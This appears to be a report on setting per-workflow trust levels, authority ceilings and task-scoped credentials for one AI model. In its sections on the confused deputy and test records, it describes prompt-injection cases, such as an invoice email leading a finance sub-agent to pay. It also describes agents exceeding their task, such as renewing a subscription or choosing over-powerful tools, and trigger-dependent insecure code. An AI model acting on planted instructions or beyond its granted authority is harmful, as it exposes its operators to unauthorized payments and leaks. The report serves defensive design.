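# Assigning different levels of trust to one AI system across many workflows

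## What it means to trust one AI system differently in different work

An organization that uses an AI system has to decide, for each kind of work, which actions the system may take and how closely people or other software will check them. This is harder when one model does many jobs, which often happens because a company buys or builds a single model and connects it to different tools and records. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are the same whether it is balancing accounts or answering a complaint. Few companies would let complaints staff post entries in the general ledger, and the same caution applies to a model while it is handling complaints, even if it also does the accounts.

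Much of the relevant thinking is older than today's AI. Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have dealt with programs that serve several people with different access rights, and philosophers have long argued about what it means to trust someone to do something.

A workflow is a recurring kind of work with its own tools, data and parties. A manufacturer might run one model in four workflows.

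| Workflow | Task | Data the model reads | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger reconciliation | Every night, match bank transactions to ledger entries and propose corrections | Bank statements, the general ledger, invoices | The finance department; suppliers, as authors of the invoices |
| Customer support | Answer questions, look up orders, issue small refunds | Customers' messages, order and account records | Customers; the support manager |
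| Code changes | Fix bugs in the company's software | Source code, bug reports, documentation from outside | Developers; outside authors of packages and documentation |
| Price negotiation | Agree on price and delivery terms for parts | The supplier's offers, past contracts, the highest price the company would pay | The purchasing department; the supplier |

Reconciliation uses the most sensitive records but involves no live conversation with anyone outside the company. In the negotiation, the model has access to the company's secret top price while it exchanges messages with a supplier who would profit from learning it. The supplier is a counterparty, meaning a party the model deals with on the company's behalf and whose interests may conflict with the company's.

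### Trust, reliability and authority

People rarely trust anyone without limiting that trust to particular things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes. The philosopher Russell Hardin described trust as a relation with three parts, "A trusts B to do X". *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate philosophy thesis by Kearns (2023), adds the context as a fourth. Kearns lent a car to a friend who was newly licensed in a quiet suburb, and the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still lets the friend drive the car alone near home, but comes along in the city.

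Kearns argues that the context is necessary because "drive a car" is a perfectly good description of an action, and anyone who uses it needs a way to state the limits of their trust. This answers the objection that driving in the city and driving in the suburbs might count as two actions, which would make the context superfluous. Organizations have a practical reason to agree with Kearns, since software permissions carry names such as "issue refund" that stay the same while the circumstances change.

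*Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) uses a five-place version of the trust relation, which adds the truster's goal. This report therefore treats trust as a relation between an organization, a system, a task, a purpose and a set of conditions.

Reliability is how often the system succeeds at a task. Like trustworthiness in general, it is a property of the system, whereas trust is an attitude of whoever relies on it. Philosophy and psychology agree on that distinction, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025). A record of reliability also reflects the conditions in which it was collected, and may not carry over to others. Cerutti and colleagues imagine a military analyst who depends on a sensor with a known history of failures. If most failures follow sandstorms and a sandstorm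 has just passed, the long-run average is a poor guide to whether today's reading is correct.

They express the record as a triple T = (belief, disbelief, uncertainty), whose parts sum to 1, and express confidence that the record applies in the present context as a second triple, C. The resulting trust W has to meet four conditions:

- if C = (1, 0, 0), full confidence, then W = T;
- if C = (0, 1, 0), full disbelief, then W = (0, 1, 0);
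- if C = (0, 0, 1), complete uncertainty, then W = (0, 0, 1);
- the belief in W never exceeds the belief in T.

None of the eleven existing operators they examined meets all four requirements, so they constructed a new one. Suppose the manufacturer's model has earned T = (0.95, 0.02, 0.03) at reconciling ledgers, and nobody knows whether skill at reconciling predicts skill at haggling. Then C and W are both (0, 0, 1). The company has no grounds for either trusting or distrusting the model as a negotiator, despite its 0.95 for reconciling ledgers.

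Authority is the set of actions that the organization permits a system to take, as distinct from what the system is able to do. What the organization intends can differ from what its software allows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every pair of operation and resource available to the agent at a given time, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. If the written policy covers one ledger but the agent's password opens all of them, its effective authority extends to all of them.

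High reliability does not by itself justify wide authority. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* compares an employee, a conventional program and an AI agent, each with an approved invoice to process. All three can process the invoice, so a success rate on invoices would not reveal how they differ when a subscription renewal turns up along the way. The employee recognizes a new commitment and asks a superior, the program stops because the case falls outside its rules, and the agent may infer that renewing serves the task and try to pay.

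The amount of checking matters as well. Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, use the example of a software patch. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the severity of a failure and the agent's consistency matter most, because nobody will notice a subtle mistake until the software breaks, and the same agent will also make the next decision unsupervised. Whether an action can be undone matters too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, want trust to match a delegate's true capabilities, but with stricter limits where nobody can undo the result. Sending an email takes the same writing skill as drafting it, but calls for stricter limits because a sent email usually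 can't be taken back.

A trust level has two parts: how much authority the organization gives the model in a stated context, and how much checking goes with that authority. Philosophers would recognize the second part, since past some threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less that person trusts them. Many would also say that real trust can be betrayed, which separates it from relying on an object such as an alarm clock. An organization can set a model's permissions without settling whether the model can be trusted in that sense or only relied on.

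### What receives the trust

When a company says it trusts "the system", it could mean the model weights, the deployed service, an agent with its own identity, or a single run, which is one execution of one task from dispatch to finish.

A model's weights are a poor place to attach permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the model (weights, architecture and training history) from the agent (a configured deployment with its own instructions and tools) and the workload (the running process). Two deployments of the same weights have the same model identity even if they behave differently, so a permission attached to the weights would apply in all four of the manufacturer's workflows. It also would not prevent many problems, since an attacker can tamper with instructions, steal a credential or abuse a tool without changing the weights.

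A deployed service is narrower, but it tends to accumulate standing access. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes deployments that tie credentials to a host machine for as long as the host exists, even when no task needs them.

Agent identities solve a different problem, attribution. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses an employee's login, every later log shows the employee. For this reason, *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) and Ibrahim and Li's *Overlaying Governance* (2026) give agents identities distinct from their users'. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's credentials should be limited in scope and lifetime, and that the agent should be unable to transfer them. Still, one identity can persist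 through many tasks, so an investigator can use it to establish who acted but not what the current task requires.

Most recent designs therefore attach authority to each run. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* even defines an agent as one task-scoped run, so the same software counts as a new agent when it works on a different task or on tomorrow's schedule. The main reason is that nobody can list the necessary permissions until there is a task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, but it needs nothing else in the user's account. If it is then told to summarize the issue, it no longer needs permission to write.

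Using a separate run for each task also limits damage. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose starting a new agent instance for each task and discarding it when the task ends, along with any malicious text it picked up. A separate, persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile, and filters control what passes between the two. Without these filters, malicious text from one run could reach later runs through shared memory.

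Separate runs of a model share the same weights. If the model is vulnerable to a particular wording, a thousand fresh runs are too, and their failures will not be independent. The same is true if the model is working against its owner. It therefore makes sense to track evidence of reliability separately from authority, which belongs to each run. Evidence of reliability applies to the weights in a given configuration and needs renewal when either changes, which is why the Singapore Consensus calls for developers to announce fine-tuning and capability upgrades.

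### The chain of principals

A run seldom acts for one party alone. A principal is a person, organization or agent whose authority or instructions count in a decision. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), call it "the unit of accountability". Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review of 89 sources, arrange the principals in five layers:

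1. the human user, whose request is the source of legitimate authority;
2. the operator, meaning the organization that configures the agent, sets policy and supplies credentials;
3. the orchestrating agent, which breaks the task into steps and decides when to act;
4. the sub-agents that the orchestrator starts for particular steps;
5. the tools, such as databases, mailboxes and payment services, that carry out the operation.

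In customer support, a customer asks for a refund, company policy caps the amount, the orchestrator hands the order lookup to a sub-agent, and a payment service moves the money. Authority should only shrink with each delegation. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes this a formal requirement, which here means the lookup sub-agent can read one order but cannot pay anyone. The nightly reconciliation runs without a user present, so its authority has to trace back to whoever in finance scheduled it.

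Pranav V and colleagues observe that a developer who approves a design once and never rereads it keeps relying on the agent that wrote the design as other agents build code on top of it.

Surapani and colleagues take the tool invocation as their unit of analysis, meaning any request through the model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, send or retrieve something. They include reads that look harmless. Two records become relevant together at each invocation, one of who delegated which authority to whom and one of where the content that motivated the request came from. Tools appear in both records. For example, an agent needs permission to open a mailbox, and strangers can leave text in it. An organization can thus set the trust level for a run and still check each invocation within it.

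### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Two of their other principles support it: programs and users should start with no access and gain it only by explicit permission, and the system should check every access to every object, including repeated ones.

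For an AI agent, a list of permitted tools is too coarse to satisfy the principle. *Five Primitives* notes that a rule allowing an agent to reach the payments service doesn't specify which payments it may make. Surapani and colleagues would also limit the recipient and amount in each call, the data returned to the model, and what a sub-agent inherits.

A program can misuse permissions it was given for good reasons. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have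 permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to indicate that this write was for the user and should rely only on the user's permissions.

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

AI agents recreate the problem through prompt injection, in which text the model reads makes it act on someone else's instructions. Surapani and colleagues trace a case that could easily occur in the manufacturer's finance department. A user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without specifying that the task was read-only, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The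 service can verify who called it but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

The harm depends on what the run could access, regardless of how crude or clever the text was. A run with only read access could not have made a payment. Developers also cannot simply train models to ignore everything they read because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents often have to take direction from what they find. For example, a tool's documentation is supposed to change how the agent uses the tool.

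### Why an instruction in a prompt enforces nothing

A company could write "never issue a refund above 50 dollars" in the support agent's instructions. The model receives this sentence as text, alongside the customer's messages. The instruction makes a large refund less likely, but no component would block one. An attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that even if a gatekeeper correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%.

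Access-control systems have a decision point, which evaluates the policy (often as rules over recorded facts about the request), and an enforcement point, which allows or blocks the action. Both must sit outside the model and treat its output as a proposal. *Delegation Without Trust* treats this separation as the requirement on which the others depend, because a hijacked model that controls access will grant it. Running the checks as separate code inside the agent's own process helps only partly. *Five Primitives* calls such checks the most common approach in practice and the weakest structurally, because they can fail together with the agent and the same team changes both under the same deadlines.

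Surapani and colleagues say that training and careful prompting still help by reducing the number of bad proposals that reach the enforcement point. They also describe a trade-off in where to put the enforcement point. A check close to the model has access to the task and the conversation but is easier to bypass, while a check at the payment service is hard to bypass but may receive only a valid credential and an amount.

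External enforcement can also apply only the limits that someone has been able to state. In the price negotiation, it can block any offer above the manufacturer's top price. It would still allow foolish concessions below that price, so the company depends on the model to negotiate reliably within the limit.

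## Setting the starting level from test results and possible damage

Once an organization can enforce a limit, it still has to choose one. Before a workflow goes live, the organization can base that choice on how often the model failed in tests and how much damage a failure would do.

### The expected-loss rule

For a given workflow, let p be the chance that a run fails, D the average damage from a failure, and n the number of runs per month. The expected monthly loss is

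n × p × D

and the organization grants the authority in question only if this stays within T, the monthly loss it is prepared to accept. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, wants organizations to fix their tolerances and severity ratings before anyone looks at the test results, since it is easy to find reasons for a looser limit after a disappointing test. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), the business owner scores the possible damage from 1 to 10 and the chief risk officer countersigns the score.

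The possible damage, D, is usually easier to change than the probability of failure, p. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) splits damage into the value at risk, how much the system may change without a human, and how far a failure spreads before someone notices it. An organization can therefore reduce its expected loss by narrowing the model's authority or monitoring it at more points, even if the model fails just as often.

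Checking and reversibility both work through D. Suppose a checker stops a share c of failures before they take effect, and the company can undo a share r of the rest at a cost of R each. If a failure that nobody stops or undoes costs F, then

D = (1 − c) × [r × R + (1 − r) × F].

If F is $2,000, a checker who catches 90% of failures reduces D to $200. If the company can also undo 80% of the remaining failures for $100 each, D falls to $48.

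Checking costs money too. Lonkar compares accepting a result that has probability q of being correct with paying k to have a person review it, when an error survives review with probability e. Accepting costs (1 − q) × D on average, and reviewing costs k + e × D, where D is now the damage from an error that gets through. Review is cheaper when

q < 1 − e − k/D.

If an error costs less than a review, the right-hand side is negative and review never pays, however unreliable the model is.

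### What a clean test record allows

If the model completes 300 independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the failure rate that would leave a 5% chance of a clean record. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p = 0.99%. The rule of three approximates this 95% upper bound as 3 divided by the number of tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. With a bound of 1%, a workflow with 10,000 runs a month could still have about 100 failures a month.

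The bound on the failure rate can be much higher than the forecast chance that the next run will fail. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), Taneja and Weber of Pheo, which sells software that controls agents' actions, illustrate the difference with ten clean runs. Those runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%, but if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the eleventh run fails is only 1 in 12. The same calculation for 300 clean runs gives 1 in 302, or about 33 failures in 10,000 runs.

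An upper bound is suitable for a pass-or-fail limit, but a comparison between two options should use best estimates for both. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that upper bounds chosen for safety can backfire in later decision calculations. For example, if a clerk is known to make mistakes 0.6% of the time, a company that compared this rate with the model's 1% upper bound would keep the clerk, even though its best estimate of the model's error rate is 0.33%.

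### Two workflows with the same test record

Suppose the manufacturer's model has 300 clean tests in each of two workflows, customer support and ledger reconciliation. Each workflow has 10,000 runs a month, and the company will accept a loss of 6,000 dollars a month in each. In support, a failure is a refund that the customer wasn't owed, and the enforcement point caps refunds at 50 dollars. In reconciliation, a failure is a wrong correction to the ledger, which costs 2,000 dollars on average because it may lead the company to pay a supplier twice. A review costs 2 dollars, and 0.1% of results are still wrong after review. These figures are invented.

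| | Customer support | Ledger reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per failure, without review | $50 | $2,000 |
| Monthly loss at a 1% failure rate | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Clean tests needed to act without review (3 × n × D / T) | 250 | 10,000 |
| Review pays if the chance of a correct result is below | 95.9% | 99.8% |
| Starting level | Issue refunds up to $50; staff see only exceptions | Propose corrections; a clerk approves each one |

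*Recursive Governance* has a five-step scale that could serve as trust levels: (1) a person approves every action; (2) a person can stop an action before a timeout; (3) a person reads the logs daily; (4) a person sees only exceptions; (5) nobody reviews individual actions. Support would start on the fourth step and reconciliation on the first, even if both used the same model and had passed the same number of tests.

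Approval by a clerk isn't quite enough for reconciliation. If the clerk catches 90% of the wrong corrections, the loss at the bound is still 20,000 dollars. The company could also hold the resulting payments until the end of the month, so it can undo most of the remaining errors. With the figures from the earlier example, this reduces the loss to 4,800 dollars.

Support passes by a small margin. One failure in its 300 tests would have raised the upper bound to about 1.6% and the monthly loss to about $7,900. In that case, the company could run more tests, or lower the refund cap to $35 and start immediately.

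When damage is hard to price, the method in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) needs only an estimate of how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. Suppose the system's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and both are equally likely at the start. Each clean test, meaning one without a failure, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995. If a wrong deployment is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, those odds have to fall to 1 to 100 before deployment is justified, which takes 915 clean tests. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204.

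A small expected loss can also hide a possible disaster. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $5 million adds only $500 to the expected loss of a run, even if the company could not survive the loss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about averages and keeps safety violations out of its overall reliability score. Lonkar proves that a weighted average can rank one system above another even if the higher-ranked system gets a critical item, such as the sign of an amount, wrong every time. Lonkar's remedy is to set a separate limit for each critical type of error and require the upper bound for that error to stay within it.

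Taneja and Weber vary the amount of evidence they require by type of action. They propose 29 clean runs for editing documentation, where they would tolerate a 10% failure rate, and 149 for changing business logic, where they would tolerate 2%. For deleting a code repository, they propose that no number of clean runs should be enough, because a good record doesn't make the deletion recoverable. Allowing deletion if failures were sufficiently rare would make little difference in practice, because showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests.

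### When the bound does not hold

The rule of three assumes independent tests. Invoices from one supplier usually share a template, so a model that reads one correctly will probably read the next one correctly. Lonkar warns against counting them as separate trials. Kaur adjusts for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 300 tests used ten invoices from each of 30 suppliers and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 158 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur describes this as an approximation.

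Clean test results are even weaker evidence if the tests differ from the real work. Kaur shows that they then put no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment, unless there is reason to think that the two sets of inputs are alike. All the failures could be in a kind of input that was rare in the tests but makes up most of the real work. For example, the manufacturer might test the model on domestic invoices and then acquire a German subsidiary, whose invoices show 1,250.00 as 1.250,00. The 300 clean tests would reveal very little about how the model reads those.

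Taneja and Weber point out that if human reviewers rejected the bad proposals during a pilot and the company counted only the approved runs, the clean record is evidence about the reviewers. The company needs to know how the model would do without them, so it should score each proposal as the model made it, before anyone corrects or rejects it.

Adversaries choose their inputs. Suppose one ordinary customer message in 1,000 contains a phrasing that makes the model grant an undeserved refund. A test with 300 ordinary messages has a 74% chance of missing it. If a customer discovers the phrasing and posts it online, it might appear in 2,000 of the next month's 10,000 conversations, and the company would lose $100,000 instead of the $5,000 it had calculated. A larger sample of ordinary messages would be more likely to include this phrasing, but it would still not represent what people write when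 they are trying to get money.

The company can hire people to attack the model first. Kaur counts a campaign of adaptive attacks as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the previous ones. A failed campaign is also weak evidence unless the same campaign usually succeeds against a model known to be vulnerable and usually fails against a safe one.

A limit on total authority gives a firmer guarantee than either kind of test. If the enforcement point blocks any refund that would bring the day's total above 200 dollars, refund losses in a 30-day month cannot exceed 6,000 dollars, whatever customers write. The price negotiation needs such limits from the start, because the supplier writes every message the model receives and the risk of a leak also depends on the type of recipient.

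### How much one model's reliability changes with context

Separate tests for each workflow are worth paying for only if a model's reliability varies between tasks, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that it does. These Google researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times, without letting them use tools. From the answers, they estimated how often a model is right on a single try and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

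| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16, math and symbols | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 tries have to be right. Some widening is inevitable, because small error rates add up over repeated tries. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time. A company that runs each test case once will often miss these intermittent failures. Failing one question also only weakly predicted failing its variants, so testing one example of each kind of task isn't enough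 either.

The differences between subjects matter more for assigning trust. Gemini 4 Carbon would get through nearly all of the math and symbol families without a mistake but only about 70% of the vision families. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its score by 42.4 points on math and symbols but by only 3.1 points on vision. For the manufacturer, tests on ledger exports, which are text, are therefore a poor guide to how well the model reads scanned invoices. People's sense of difficulty is a poor guide too, since the human participants did best on the vision questions.

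These scores don't measure how often the models fail at everyday work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their development panel got wrong, so the exam is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target those models directly. The researchers also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 4 points.

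To measure this kind of sensitivity in agents, Rabanser and colleagues rerun the same tasks after harmless changes, such as reordering the fields in a database response or using a different date format, and divide the new success rate by the old one. A company could do this with its own records.

Reliability can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the task. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security vendor CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, on 50 coding tasks. CrowdStrike added phrases about who the code was for to the model's instructions, in 121 combinations, and sent every prompt five times. A second model graded the security of the code. The grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when CrowdStrike compared its grades with a person's on 85 samples.

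Without any trigger words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%.

That comparison is fairly weak by itself. Each combination produced 250 responses, so the gap is between two and three standard errors, and a few gaps of that size could appear by chance among 121 combinations. More persuasively, CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for several politically sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. Random grading errors would tend to weaken such a pattern, though a grader that reacted to the same words could produce one. CrowdStrike does not know the cause but suggests it may be an unintended effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political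 line. Newer models may not have this weakness, but a company can guard against similar ones by testing with the exact instructions it will deploy, including its name, location and line of business.

### The Defense Department's risk index of 1985

The US Defense Department once had a formula for requiring different levels of assurance from the same computer in different settings. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), also known as CSC-STD-003-85, rated the most sensitive data on a system (Rmax) and the clearance of its least-cleared user (Rmin), both from 0 to 7. When Rmax was higher, the risk index was

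Risk index = Rmax − Rmin.

The index determined the minimum security class of the system. The classes ran from C1 up through C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, and higher classes demanded more protective features and stronger evidence that they worked. Take a computer with Top Secret data, which has a rating of 5. If the least-cleared user has a Secret clearance, rated 3, the index is 2 and the computer needs class B2. The requirement changes with the users, even though the machine and the data stay the same:

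| Least-cleared user | Rmin | Risk index | Minimum class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, with special background investigation | 5 | 0 | C2 |
| Secret | 3 | 2 | B2 |
| Confidential | 2 | 3 | B3 |
| No clearance, but authorized for sensitive unclassified data | 1 | 4 | A1 |
| No clearance or authorization | 0 | 5 | None sufficient |

The C2 in the first row applies when some users have no need to know everything on the system. The other classes are for "open" environments, in which application developers lack clearances or the organization has poor control over software changes. When developers had clearances and the organization controlled changes well, an index of 3 called for only B2. For an index of 5 or more, the Center considered the necessary protection to be beyond the technology of the time and told organizations to add physical, personnel or administrative safeguards.

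The Center counted people with no direct connection to the system as users if they supplied input that nobody reliably reviewed. This definition suits AI systems well. Under it, a supplier whose invoices go straight to the manufacturer's model is an uncleared user of that model.

The scale is too coarse for a company. It rates financial, proprietary and private data all at 1, so all four of the manufacturer's workflows would have an index of 1 unless some of the data belonged to a specially restricted category. The index also has no term for what a system can do, so a model that reads only public web pages but can send payments would get a 0. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) acknowledges that the index leaves out the severity of the threat and the importance of the mission. It allows a higher class where there are many low-clearance users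 or large amounts of highly sensitive data, but it doesn't account for the number of operations, which the expected-loss rule multiplies by.

The classes are the hardest part to apply to AI. A class described a particular configuration of hardware and software, and a manager could use a B2 system wherever the index called for B2 or less. An AI model has no comparable rating that holds across workflows, because its failure rate can change with the format of an invoice or the wording of its instructions.

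## Limiting authority to what the task needs

Good test results can justify giving the model some authority in a workflow, but most runs need only part of that authority. The company can therefore set an authority ceiling before each run starts, which is the most that run may ever do.

### The ceiling as an intersection

The ceiling depends on what the company has approved for the task, what the person who started the run may do, and what the agent service may do. The agent service is the software account through which the model acts. A run gets only the permissions that appear in all three sets:

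ceiling = task ∩ person ∩ service

Suppose a developer asks the model to fix a bug in the manufacturer's billing software. The permissions here are invented.

| Permission | Task | Developer | Agent service | This run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the billing code | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Save changes to a separate branch | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Run the tests | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
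| Propose the change for review | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Read production logs | yes | no | yes | no |
| Edit the build pipeline | yes | yes | no | no |
| Publish a package | no | yes | yes | no |
| Merge into the main version | no | yes | no | no |

The run can write a fix, test it and propose it to reviewers. The agent service can open the production logs, which would help with many bugs, but the run can't read them because this developer has no right to see the customer data they contain. Without the developer's column, anyone could get around that restriction by asking the agent, which is the confused deputy problem again.

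Because only permissions in all three sets take effect, an unnecessary permission in one set does no harm unless the other two also contain it. But a task fails if any set lacks a permission the task needs.

Each entry should name an operation, a resource and a limit that fits the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user with a $500 limit who tells an agent to pay $100. The agent should not be able to pay $499. If two sets contain different limits for the same operation, the run gets the stricter one.

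Commercial systems already compute parts of this intersection. When an app acts for a user on the code-hosting site GitHub, it can reach only what both the user and the app may reach. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* describes a role in Amazon's cloud that can list, read, write and delete files in one storage area. A policy for a single session can remove the permission to delete, but it can't add anything the role lacks. The caller's own permissions don't apply once it takes on the role, so a company relying on this mechanism alone would cover the task and service columns but would have to check the developer's itself.

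### Credentials bound to one task

The company enforces the ceiling through a credential, a digital token that a service checks before it acts. The company can issue the credential when the run starts, write the ceiling into it and set it to expire soon afterwards. A GitHub app can get a token that lasts one hour and restrict it to named repositories and permissions. On AWS, a temporary session can be as short as 15 minutes.

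A short credential lifetime achieves little by itself, since an agent can delete a file in seconds. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested what limiting a credential's permissions adds. Five small open models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Each model read material containing a malicious instruction and chose its next action. Hagverdiyev recorded the resulting request and sent it unchanged to the service under different credentials, so variation in the models' choices could not explain any difference in the results.

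When the credential named the task and had an expiry time but listed no permitted actions or resources, 8.9% to 37.8% of the models' decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. With credentials that listed the permitted actions and resources, none did, and the service never refused a permitted request. The design almost guaranteed the zero, because "harmful" meant outside the task's list and the credential enforced that same list. The experiment is more informative about how much harm a broad credential allows. Hagverdiyev also supplied the lists, so the result doesn't show that a company could produce good ones for thousands of tasks.

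Someone who steals a token can normally use it until it expires. One of Hagverdiyev's credentials also required the caller to prove that it held a secret key, and the service rejected a stolen token when the caller didn't have the key.

The credential should also record whose authority the run is using. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), a draft that has not been adopted as a standard, proposes short-lived tokens that name both the person and the agent, and neither name can change as the request passes from service to service. When an agent starts on a schedule, the token typically names the agent itself as the principal. In the manufacturer's nightly reconciliation, the person's set of permissions would then be identical to the service's, and only the task's list could limit what the run may do. This is another reason to trace the run's authority to whoever in finance scheduled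 it.

### Deciding what a task needs

The person's rights and the service's rights are usually already recorded in some system, but someone or something has to list the rights the task needs. The agent itself is a poor choice for this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. There are four main alternatives.

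| Method | When it sets the limit | What it reads | What people can inspect before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template written by people | Before any request arrives | The type of task | The full list |
| Trained classifier | When the request arrives | The task description | The predicted list, without reasons |
| Policy generated by a language model | When the request arrives | The request and context that developers trust | The policy and its written reasons |
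| Live judgement | At each action | The action, the person, the data and recent behavior | Only the fixed rules |

### Templates written by people

Someone who knows the work can write a list of permissions for each type of task, such as fixing a bug or updating a dependency. GitHub works this way for apps, where a new app has no permissions by default and its developer should select the minimum it needs. Anyone can read a task's list before the first run, and nothing the model reads later can change it.

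The drawback is that one template has to serve every task of its type. If one bug in 20 requires the production logs, the template either gives all 20 runs access to the logs or makes the one that needs them fail. Narrower templates help, but people have to maintain them, and each request then has to be matched to the right one.

*Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to find permissions that a coding task doesn't need. An agent does the task with all the requested permissions, then repeats it once for each permission with that permission removed. If the resulting software still passes its functional tests, the task didn't need the permission. The agent's instructions stay the same, so only its access differs between runs. If it is denied access, it may find another way to finish the task.

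Testing a template with 12 permissions on one task takes 13 runs. Removing permissions one at a time can also give the wrong result when the agent can find the same information in two places. Each of the two permissions will look unnecessary, even though the task fails when both are removed. A company should therefore run the task again with only the shortened list of permissions before adopting it.

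### A classifier that predicts permissions

In September 2026, Noyan's *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested a classifier that predicts a task's permissions from its description. The test used 600 synthetic task prompts for six departments of a fictional company. A language model labeled each prompt with the minimum set of permissions the task needed, out of 15 such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* compared 60 of these labels with human review and found almost perfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.967), though this was measured after the reviewers had settled their disagreements.

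The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the prompts and tested it on the other 100.

To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have 2 and three have 1, so an agent that holds all 15 has an exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31. The table compares each arrangement with that baseline.

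| Limits in force | Average exposure removed, out of 31 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Department's role limits | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Both | 26.15 | 84.4% |

Role limits remove so little because a department's list has to cover everything its staff might do. Of the 4.89 points of exposure that remained under the classifier, only 0.53 came from permissions the tasks didn't need.

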